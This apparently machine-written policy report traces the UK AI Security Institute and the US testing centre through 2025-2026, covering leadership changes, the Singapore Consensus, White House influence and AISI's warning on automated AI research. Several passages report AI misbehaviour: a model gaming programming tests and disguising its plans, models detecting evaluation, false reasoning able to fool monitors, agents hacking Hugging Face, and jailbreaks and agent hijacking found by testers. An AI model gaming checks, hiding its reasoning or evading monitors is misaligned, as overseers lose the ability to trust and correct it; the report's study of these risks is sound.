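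AISI's biggest loss was its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would stay on as an adviser. He called AISI his favourite job to date and thought friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen. He had a reason to be positive, because he was also using the essay to recruit his successor, but he didn't complain about the new name, though he was leaving and could easily have done so.

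Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team joined him in founding Resolution, and family reasons don't explain their decision. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which could make it as big as the whole US centre. The founders argue that theoretical work on alignment needs a large organisation of its own, and they make no complaint about AISI. Still, AISI has to rebuild a team whose subject is among the hardest to justify as "security", while competing with a richer employer.

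In July 2026 the UK government announced that it would scrap the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI from the start. Computer Weekly reports that AISI and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, moved to the Cabinet Office. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) describes the Cabinet Office as a department that supports the prime minister's work.

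### The American directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, resigned after President Trump's inauguration, as the new administration planned to restructure the institute. THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reports that in July 2025 Ilott filled the vacancy she had left as chair of the international network of institutes.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. He moved across the country and gave up equity in Anthropic to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Four days after he started, the White House had him removed. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

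The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction while he was still being hired. The accounts differ on whether Burns had started and who made the decision. The Post's version is more convincing because it explains why the department would drop someone it had just recruited.

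Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the same month. He had resigned by 20 July, as Mitchell (2026) first reported in *SCOOP*. The Commerce Department confirmed this without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting director, two weeks after NIST (2026) announced his confirmation. He still held both jobs in November.

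The centre then lost Paul Christiano as its head of safety, a post he had held since 2024. Transformer still described him in that role in July 2026, but when he gave a series of public lectures that autumn he was an adviser, and his main job was leading the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of alignment. He said in the lectures that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip".

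He is among the people most worried about loss of control, yet he stayed for at least a year after the centre dropped "safety" from its name. His new position raises a conflict of interest, because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, while advising a centre that tests OpenAI's models.

### A line to the White House

The plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House became public on 12 October 2026. CNA, citing The Information, wrote that they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the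 centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it didn't name. It cited two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff from reprisals. Former officials may bear a grudge or be out of touch, so their word alone would be weak evidence. But The Information's sources were a White House official and a senior Commerce official, neither of whom had an obvious reason to invent this. Some such arrangement very probably exists, though it is much less certain how many people it covers and whether anyone at the White House approves the centre's findings.

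Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. In the copy of the story printed by Argentina's La Nación, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter needing secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others thought being closer to the President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

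Advisers who work close to decision-makers might at least get a hearing. When the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, Fall was reportedly briefed and his staff had tested the model, but Transformer found that their work had little influence on the decision. By November there was no sign of extra money, and the centre still lacked a permanent head.

It is also unclear whom the centre would advise. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Cairncross had clashed with Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. If the centre answers to one side in a quarrel like this, the other side has an excuse to ignore its results. Trump added another overseer in October by making Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his coordinator for AI.

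AISI is also close to the head of government, which isn't a problem in itself. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and it has moved to the Cabinet Office. But the British government announced those changes, and a named minister is responsible for AI. The American arrangement is informal, and the public knows about it only through anonymous officials. If a White House aide asked the centre to soften a finding about an American model, outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because the centre no longer publishes such findings.

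### How much did the renaming matter?

Little of this was a direct result of the renaming. Kelly resigned before it, and the centre was already small. Ten months after dropping "safety" from the centre's name, the Commerce Department tried to hire a former Anthropic researcher as director, which suggests it still cared about AI safety.

Burns's removal had a more recent cause. In March 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The dispute may also have affected Fall's time at the centre. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic announced on 12 June that the Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The department lifted the order after about two weeks. Anthropic said the centre's researchers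 had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Fall left within a month, but only the timing connects his resignation to the dispute.

The White House also seems to have taken an interest in the centre because AI models had become more capable. In 2025 few White House officials had much reason to care who ran a small testing office inside NIST. After Mythos Preview showed what a model could do in a cyber-attack, several senior officials wanted a say in AI testing. The centre got into trouble partly because AI testing had become more important.

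The US centre's new name and the later interference plausibly have the same source, an administration that expects the centre to serve its political priorities. Anyone who predicted political interference in June 2025 was right. But the British government had dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier, and that institute went on to hire far more people.

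## What did the Singapore Consensus agree, and who agreed to it?

The Singapore Consensus is a list of technical research problems in AI safety. More than 100 academics, company employees and officials drew it up in spring 2025, less than three months after Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. It is good evidence that experts from rival countries and companies still agreed on what needed studying. It shows much less about governments, because none signed it and it came with no money. AISI staff took part, but neither the 2025 edition nor the 2026 update lists a contributor from the US centre.

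### How the text was made

Singapore's government held the conference on 26 April 2025, with participants from 11 countries. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark as saying that the Paris summit had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". Tegmark had condemned the Paris declaration and was on the committee that planned the Singapore conference, so he had a stake in its success.

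The committee's eight members were all academics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They prepared a draft from the *International AI Safety Report* and existing research agendas, including those of AISI, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Every participant received the draft and could comment in writing or in person, and the writers revised it several times. One of the writers was Stephen Casper, who had mocked the name of the Paris summit. The final version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 8 May, twelve days after the conference.

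This process made agreement fairly easy, because the draft already contained the participants' own agendas and they had little reason to remove each other's topics. People who think AI safety is a distraction were also unlikely to attend a conference about it. The committee left out policy, which probably helped, since governments had quarrelled about regulation in Paris.

### Assessing risk

The text sorts the research into three areas, the first of which is how to assess the danger an AI system poses. Many tests don't measure what they are supposed to. A model may score well because it has picked up the quirks of a test, or it may do well in a laboratory and badly in an office. Imprecise measurement can also lead developers to take more precautions than they need. If testers can only say that a model's chance of completing a cyber-attack is between 5% and 60%, a careful developer has to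 prepare for 60%.

Testers can also miss a model's abilities. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a behavior researchers discovered only after its release. They want more efficient ways to infer that a model has a rare or suppressed ability that nobody has managed to trigger.

A third problem is giving outside testers enough access to examine a model closely. The developer worries that testers will leak or steal the model, and testers worry that the developer will train it to pass their tests. The ideal is a "double-blind" set-up, in which the testers can't read the model's internal numbers and the developer can't see which tests they run. Song and colleagues think engineers already know how to build such systems. The open questions are how much access each kind of test needs and how to make the systems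 efficient.

### Building trustworthy systems

The second area follows the stages of ordinary safety engineering. Engineers specify what a system should do, check that this is what people want, build the system, and verify that it meets the specification.

The specification often goes wrong because a system can satisfy its wording but miss its purpose. In one documented case, a model wrote "let's hack" during scored programming tasks and found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to write such plans, it learned to disguise them. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

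Another problem is that users can often remove an open model's safeguards with a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data, and nobody has a good solution yet.

A more radical idea is to avoid building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very intelligent in one narrow field but has no autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. Both are easy to control, and Song and colleagues suggest research on making useful systems that lack at least one of the three properties. Commercial pressure works against this, since companies are trying to build general-purpose agents with all three.

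### Monitoring and intervening after release

The third area covers systems already in use. Their operators need to notice when something goes wrong, stop it and recover. Even an off-switch requires some research, because a system may be running on many machines at once, and if it is driving a car, something else has to take over safely when it stops.

The area also includes tracking AI systems and their output across the internet, and preparing society for accidents and misuse. It covers the harder case of a system that resists its operators, which AISI's control team and DARPA's AI Forge programme also work on.

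### Why there are several layers

An idea that engineers call "defence in depth" connects the three areas. No single protection is reliable, so engineers use several and hope that one catches what another misses. Testing may reveal a danger before release, careful design can make the danger less likely, and monitoring can catch some of the problems that remain.

If each of three layers missed one dangerous case in ten, and the layers failed independently, only one case in a thousand would get past all of them. But if the same cases defeated every layer, one in ten would still get through. This second possibility is quite plausible with AI systems, because a model that can tell when people are watching might behave well both in tests and under monitoring. Anthropic said, for example, that Mythos 5's false reasoning in July 2026 would probably have fooled one of the company's monitors too.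 The number that matters is therefore the joint chance of success when operators combine several methods of control, which Song and colleagues suggest researchers try to calculate.

### What rivals could share

Song and colleagues argue that competing companies and countries can share some safety research without losing much. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. A serious AI accident would hurt people outside the country where it happened and damage confidence in everyone's products. Some of the knowledge that would help prevent one gives its owner hardly any competitive advantage. As Tegmark put it, the companies "don't have to share their secret sauce". For instance, a Chinese laboratory that found its new model was helping people design a pathogen could warn American laboratories without telling them how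 it had trained the model.

The candidates for sharing include thresholds for unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents, and technical ways to check that a developer is keeping its promises. Song and colleagues concede that ways of drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive. This is a large exception, because a good test of a dangerous ability has to draw out the model's best performance. For example, a method AISI uses to measure how well a model can attack a network could also help somebody attack one.

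Research on control also has military value. The US AI Action Plan calls for interpretability research partly so that the armed forces can rely on AI, and an American official might not want China's armed forces to have the same confidence. So the argument is strongest for incident records and thresholds, weaker for detailed tests, and weaker still for techniques that would make a military system more dependable.

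### Whose consensus was it?

The listed contributors were mostly academics, non-profit staff and company employees, with a minority of officials. All took part in their "individual capacities", and their views did not necessarily reflect those of their employers. Davies reported that "leaders from 11 countries" attended, which sounds more like a meeting of ministers.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all had staff or advisers on the list. But an individual researcher's agreement that tamper resistance deserves more study doesn't commit their company to paying for it.

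The same applies to the national AI institutes. Three AISI employees contributed, along with staff from the Japanese, South Korean, Singaporean and French institutes and from the EU's AI Office. AISI let its staff work on a text that openly discusses loss of control ten weeks after it dropped "safety" from its name, which is modest evidence of continuity there. The US institute is missing from the list, and the only American public official listed worked for New York City. The US institute's new name can't explain its absence, because it still had "safety" in its name that April.

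No government adopted the Consensus, and it set no deadlines or budgets. Singapore's government went further than any other by organising the conference and promoting the result. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority called the Consensus a "living document" and a basis for technical collaboration.

Even the experts agreed on less than the word "consensus" suggests. The *Singapore Consensus* quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on loss of control, which some experts consider implausible within the next several years and others consider likely. But people who disagree about the size of a danger can still want the same research, and someone who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy may still want an off-switch that works.

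### The 2026 edition

Singapore held a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the updated text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in July. The main change in participation was that large Chinese companies joined.

| Contributors | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or advisers of large US developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
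| Staff of large Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| AISI staff | Three | One |
| US centre staff | None | None |
| Governments that adopted the text | None | None |

The contributors made society's resilience a fourth area because attempts to prevent misuse had not been enough. They also gave more attention to open models, which they estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and to models that detect when they are being tested. They still thought current systems were not capable enough to cause a full loss of control, but they now described behaviour that undermines control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". The 2025 text had treated such behaviour mainly as something to assess and forecast.

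A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs (least privilege) and continuing to check its behaviour while it runs. An AISI employee contributed to the new edition, which came out in the same month as AISI's own incident.

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that a lack of science may not be the main obstacle to managing AI's risks. They wanted stronger incentives and accountability for developers, but said the Consensus was not a policy document. They argued that treating AI as a race between powers was in no nation's interest, whereas an American plan is titled "Winning the Race". Although the Consensus lists research priorities, they acknowledged that contributors disagreed about which research should come first.

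When Singapore's digital minister opened the May conference, she welcomed "offers of funding" for research projects that the Consensus had prioritised (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She hoped these projects would turn dialogue into action. She named no funder or sum, and there has been no sign since of who made the offers or what became of them. AISI's Alignment Project was already paying for similar research, so the lack of a dedicated fund doesn't mean the subjects went unfunded.

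Some joint work on these subjects followed. Singapore AISI's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes an evaluation the institute carried out with its South Korean counterpart, which tested whether agents could do routine office tasks without leaking private data. The institute also ran a public exercise in which participants from 14 countries attacked AI applications in English and regional languages. They found that protections were often inadequate in languages other than English. Both projects fit the Consensus, but the institutes might well have done this work without it.

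### The network of institutes drops "safety"

The institutes also cooperate through their own network, which does include the US centre. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the renaming as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex, a trade publication, reported the change under the headline *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*.

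CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members changed the network's mandate as well as its name, so pessimists have a somewhat better case here than they had with AISI. A body devoted to measurement can report that a model is dangerous without being responsible for making it safer. But the new name suited the Americans, whose centre belongs to a measurement and standards agency. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists all ten founding members at the time of the change, including the United States. The network may well be more useful with a narrower mandate than it would be if it kept a broader one and lost the Americans.

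The new name also described much of what the network already did. Singapore AISI has reported on joint exercises in which several institutes tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. An earlier exercise tested models in many languages. These exercises check the tests as well as the models. If two institutes give the same model the same task and get very different scores, their methods must differ somehow, and they can look for a difference that an institute working alone might never notice.

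The network's members met again in Seoul in summer 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their first joint guidance, written for independent testers. It covers how to choose a test that fits the question, keep results comparable, get a model's best performance and record what happened. The guidance builds on one of NIST's evaluation guides, so American work was still shaping international practice a year after the US centre dropped "safety" from its name.

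Individual institutes also published papers. In its paper, Canada's institute argued that testers should share as much as they can about their methods and withhold only sensitive details, such as data on chemical weapons. Members of the network evidently don't have to follow each other's advice, since the US centre, also a member, had reportedly received an order that June to stop publishing reports on leading models.

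### What governments took up

The clearest political action came in autumn 2026, after the summer's incidents, and most of it had no visible connection to the Consensus. On 21 September, more than 20 leaders signed a statement that the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister drafted. The statement called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. At least six of the network's ten members backed it at once or soon afterwards: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and Singapore. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* notes that the United States and China did not sign.

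Singapore then took up one item from the Consensus. On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a small pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and then work out how to exchange information securely. He wanted to include near misses and, like the 2025 Consensus, cited aviation as the model. His government had sponsored both editions, so the Consensus very likely influenced the proposal.

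Wong made his suggestion in an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. The suggestion still had no start date or list of participants. Without US government participation, such a scheme would have little power over the American companies whose agents caused most of that summer's known incidents, though Wong also wanted reports from the governments and businesses that use their models.

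## Can the institutes change what companies and ministers do?

Both institutes have persuaded companies to fix safeguards, and in November 2026 AISI's advice clearly influenced the British prime minister. But neither institute is known to have stopped or delayed a release. In summer 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models and delayed one from OpenAI, but its testing centre had little to do with either decision.

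A pessimist can accept that the tests, grants and research continued and still argue that measuring a danger doesn't restrain anyone. A food inspector who can count the bacteria in a kitchen but can't close it has to rely on the owner's good sense. The institutes were in that position from the start. On this view, they had no power to lose when they were renamed, and they kept their work in 2025 because it obstructed nobody.

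### Repairs are easier to get than delays

The best example of a repair comes from the US centre, soon after it dropped "safety" from its name. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote in its account of working with both institutes that the centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse websites and use a computer for its customers. An attacker could combine the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent to take over a customer's session and impersonate the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

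AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways to bypass its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its filters. The same month, Anthropic wrote that a universal jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than patch the one vulnerability.

The British government has claimed a wider effect. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. AISI had been helping companies strengthen their safeguards, so it probably deserves some of the credit. But the companies had their own reasons to stop people getting weapons advice from their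 products, and AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

Repairs like these suit the developer because they take a little engineering and may prevent embarrassment later. Delaying a launch is usually a much greater burden. In November 2026 AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the institute's hardest simulated network every time, and OpenAI launched the model within days. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and that wider access required an extra security review. That may be an adequate answer, since AISI had tested the model with its safeguards off. But in that account OpenAI didn't say AISI's result had prompted any of these measures, and it may well have planned them beforehand.

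On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. AISI published a stark warning the same day, and the prime minister had questioned Amodei about the risks two days earlier. The timing is the only link between the delay and either event.

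The system cards that Transformer compared credit AISI, but not the US centre, with finding weaknesses in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. This is decent evidence that AISI had more influence on those releases, though the companies didn't necessarily fix the weaknesses they listed. The centre's work on ChatGPT Agent also shows that it could find serious flaws when a company gave it the chance.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

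The US government showed in June 2026 that it could restrain a developer quickly. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate of 16 June in which a peer said President Trump gave the company less than 90 minutes to act. The administration also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it.

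Transformer describes a struggle for influence over the President on these decisions, involving David Sacks, his former AI adviser; Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary; and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Lutnick seems to have mattered less, although the centre is part of his department and might have been expected to lead. Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the early discussions on Mythos included nobody from the centre. Chris Fall, then its director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

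The process of reopening access was also political. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on it, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Less is known about GPT-5.6, but the centre had a marginal role there too.

If Anthropic's account of the centre's tests is accurate, the government restricted the models despite its own testers' favourable assessment, or without paying it much attention. So a government can restrain a developer without using its testers' findings. That shouldn't reassure a pessimist, because officials who decide this way could restrict a fairly safe model, let a dangerous one through, or lift a restriction because the right person asked. An order limiting who may use a model also doesn't stop the model from misbehaving for permitted users.

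### Two bills in Congress

No law establishes the centre, so an administration can ignore or close it. Two proposals would change that. The House science committee considered amendments to the AI Security and Innovation Act in the last week of June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had drafted the broader Great American AI Act but not introduced it by July. Their draft would give the centre far more money than it has ever had, although Obernolte proposed in 2024 that "safety" be taken out of the institute's name.

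| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Funding authorised for the centre | $20m | $100m |
| Place in government | Inside NIST, with a study of moving it | Outside NIST, still in the Commerce Department |
| New role | None, but a study of further powers | Licensing and overseeing private auditors of AI models |
| New duty on developers | None | To have a licensed auditor, but not to follow its advice |
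| Stage reached by July 2026 | Committee mark-up | Not introduced |

The $100 million would put the centre's budget slightly above AISI's. Some lawmakers tried to move the smaller bill closer to that figure, but a House rule prevents bills from allocating agencies more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, here $20 million. The larger draft also had a clause overriding state AI laws that was too broad for most Democrats. According to Transformer, the clause left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, and its sponsors have been trying to pass it in pieces.

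Neither bill appears to have become law by the end of November, when the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at about $10 million a year. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it wouldn't have given Fall a vote in June. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote growth. This could reduce one conflict of interest, though the centre would still depend on the President's advisers to take its results seriously.

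### Washington's say over British testing

AISI's influence on companies also depends on the US government. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them. Politico reported the request, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

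Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. The company was working with the US government to extend access to other countries, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month.

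AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The American policy therefore seems to have determined who tests first rather than imposed a permanent ban. The order still matters because AISI often has only days between receiving a model and its launch, so a two-week American review could easily push the British test past the release date.

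The problem had begun by early summer. On 8 July the chair of the business and trade committee said that the US had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks", according to a House of Commons transcript.

The White House's request apparently had no more legal force than AISI's agreements with the same companies. But the White House had shown in June that it could quickly close a company's foreign market, and AISI has no comparable power. A voluntary arrangement with a government works much better when the company believes that refusing will harm it.

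### The British law that hasn't come

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the promise and complains that, more than a year later, the government had introduced no bill. It proposes banning the development of superintelligence and making AISI the regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, says the government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing when it responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In a January 2026 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a member of the House of Lords said the government had "stalled".

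When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark told the UK Parliament that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This approach works reasonably well for software that analyses X-rays, because a regulator already checks medical devices, but badly for a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, because no regulator is obviously responsible for it.

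In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that summer. She also objected to Matt Clifford's new lobbying job at Anthropic. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and still chaired ARIA, the public agency that helps fund the Alignment Project. His appointment suggests that companies can also influence government, including by hiring its advisers.

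The government had listed no frontier AI bill by September, and it named none when it set out its plans at the end of November. It promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a water company's systems, the company would have to report it, but nothing the government has said about the bill suggests that the agent's developer would have to.

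### From New York to AISI's letter

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table and was often talking about AI by September. On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in Parliament about Anthropic keeping its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also make people safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

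He was in New York on 22 September for the UN General Assembly and used the trip to promote AISI as a leader in AI regulation and safety. He told business leaders he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards". Business Standard reports that Trump quickly dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The White House's request to keep new models from AISI became public the same week, which made Britain's offer to be an "honest broker" between countries look rather weak.

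AISI then began advising developers on good practice. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reported on 12 October that AISI had published technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models. The guidance is voluntary.

AISI's letter to Burnham, published on 30 November, was much more forceful. It concerned companies' growing use of AI to build their next models, and drew on three years of AISI's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. According to the figures Inc. Russia gives, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do nearly six working days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the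 year.

If this continues, an AI system could eventually design a better one without human help, and that system could then design another. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has not yet recorded an AI system developing a new model entirely on its own. But AISI argued that partial automation is also dangerous. Once AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

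AISI also pointed out that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. This undermines testing before release, because a model could do harm inside the company before anyone outside has tested it.

According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was "highly uncertain". It wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI also listed reasons progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data and AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. It acknowledged that many of its figures were the companies' own estimates.

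### What Burnham did with the warning

Burnham quoted AISI's conclusion to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, on the day the letter came out. He called the situation a "dangerous tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plans. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wants countries to agree on four things:

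1. People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

AISI was one of several influences on him. He had just spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the week before, a cyber-attack apparently assisted by AI had knocked out services at the Department for Work and Pensions. But he repeated AISI's central judgement almost word for word and asked the institute to publish the letter. The point about independent experts also addresses one of AISI's complaints, that developers set their own limits on acceptable risk and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to them. This is the strongest evidence so far that either institute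 has changed what a head of government does.

The plans require very little of the companies, however. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. AISI is to publish draft standards on monitoring frontier models, on openness about automated research and on managing risk, but they too will be voluntary. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but Downing Street didn't say how much of it AISI would get. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, argued in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Such a condition would give AISI some bargaining power with the companies.

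The G20 compact will be hard to get. It would mean little without American agreement, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Burnham also conceded that the world couldn't wait until the G20 leaders meet in November 2027.

King Charles tried a gentler approach on 17 September, when he met Hassabis, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar at Dumfries House in Scotland. He asked for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late", according to The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026). Huang replied that companies should each hold back products that weren't safe enough. Stan's *We will not lose control of our destiny* (2026) reports that nobody made any commitments. Another meeting on AI safety was planned for 4 December at Buckingham Palace, but the first gives little reason to expect binding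 promises from it.

### What information is worth without authority

The best argument for an institute without powers is that it prepares the government for when politicians decide to act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that legislation tends to come in short bursts, often after a frightening event. A government can pass an emergency law in days, but it needs years to build a team that can test a frontier model. If Britain ever creates a regulator for advanced AI, it will have to recruit AISI's staff or people with similar skills.

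The two countries' experience in 2026 partly supports this, but information seems to help later action only where somebody in power wants to hear it. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham had a considered warning from AISI and used it. The American government had a comparable scare over Mythos, and its centre had also done the testing, but the people making the decision relied mostly on other sources.

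An institute can also become an excuse for not legislating. Researchers at Anthropic had warned that AI might kill everybody, and the company had kept a model from AISI. In September the Cabinet Office replied that Britain had the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", which was true but addressed neither problem.

Delay also has a downside. Even if the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled only every eight months, the slower of AISI's two estimates, it would have grown more than tenfold between Labour's manifesto and AISI's letter.

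An institute that relies on information also has to share it promptly. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that AISI took almost two months to answer a meeting request from the committee he chairs, then offered a date when Parliament wasn't sitting. AISI would need MPs to give it legal powers.

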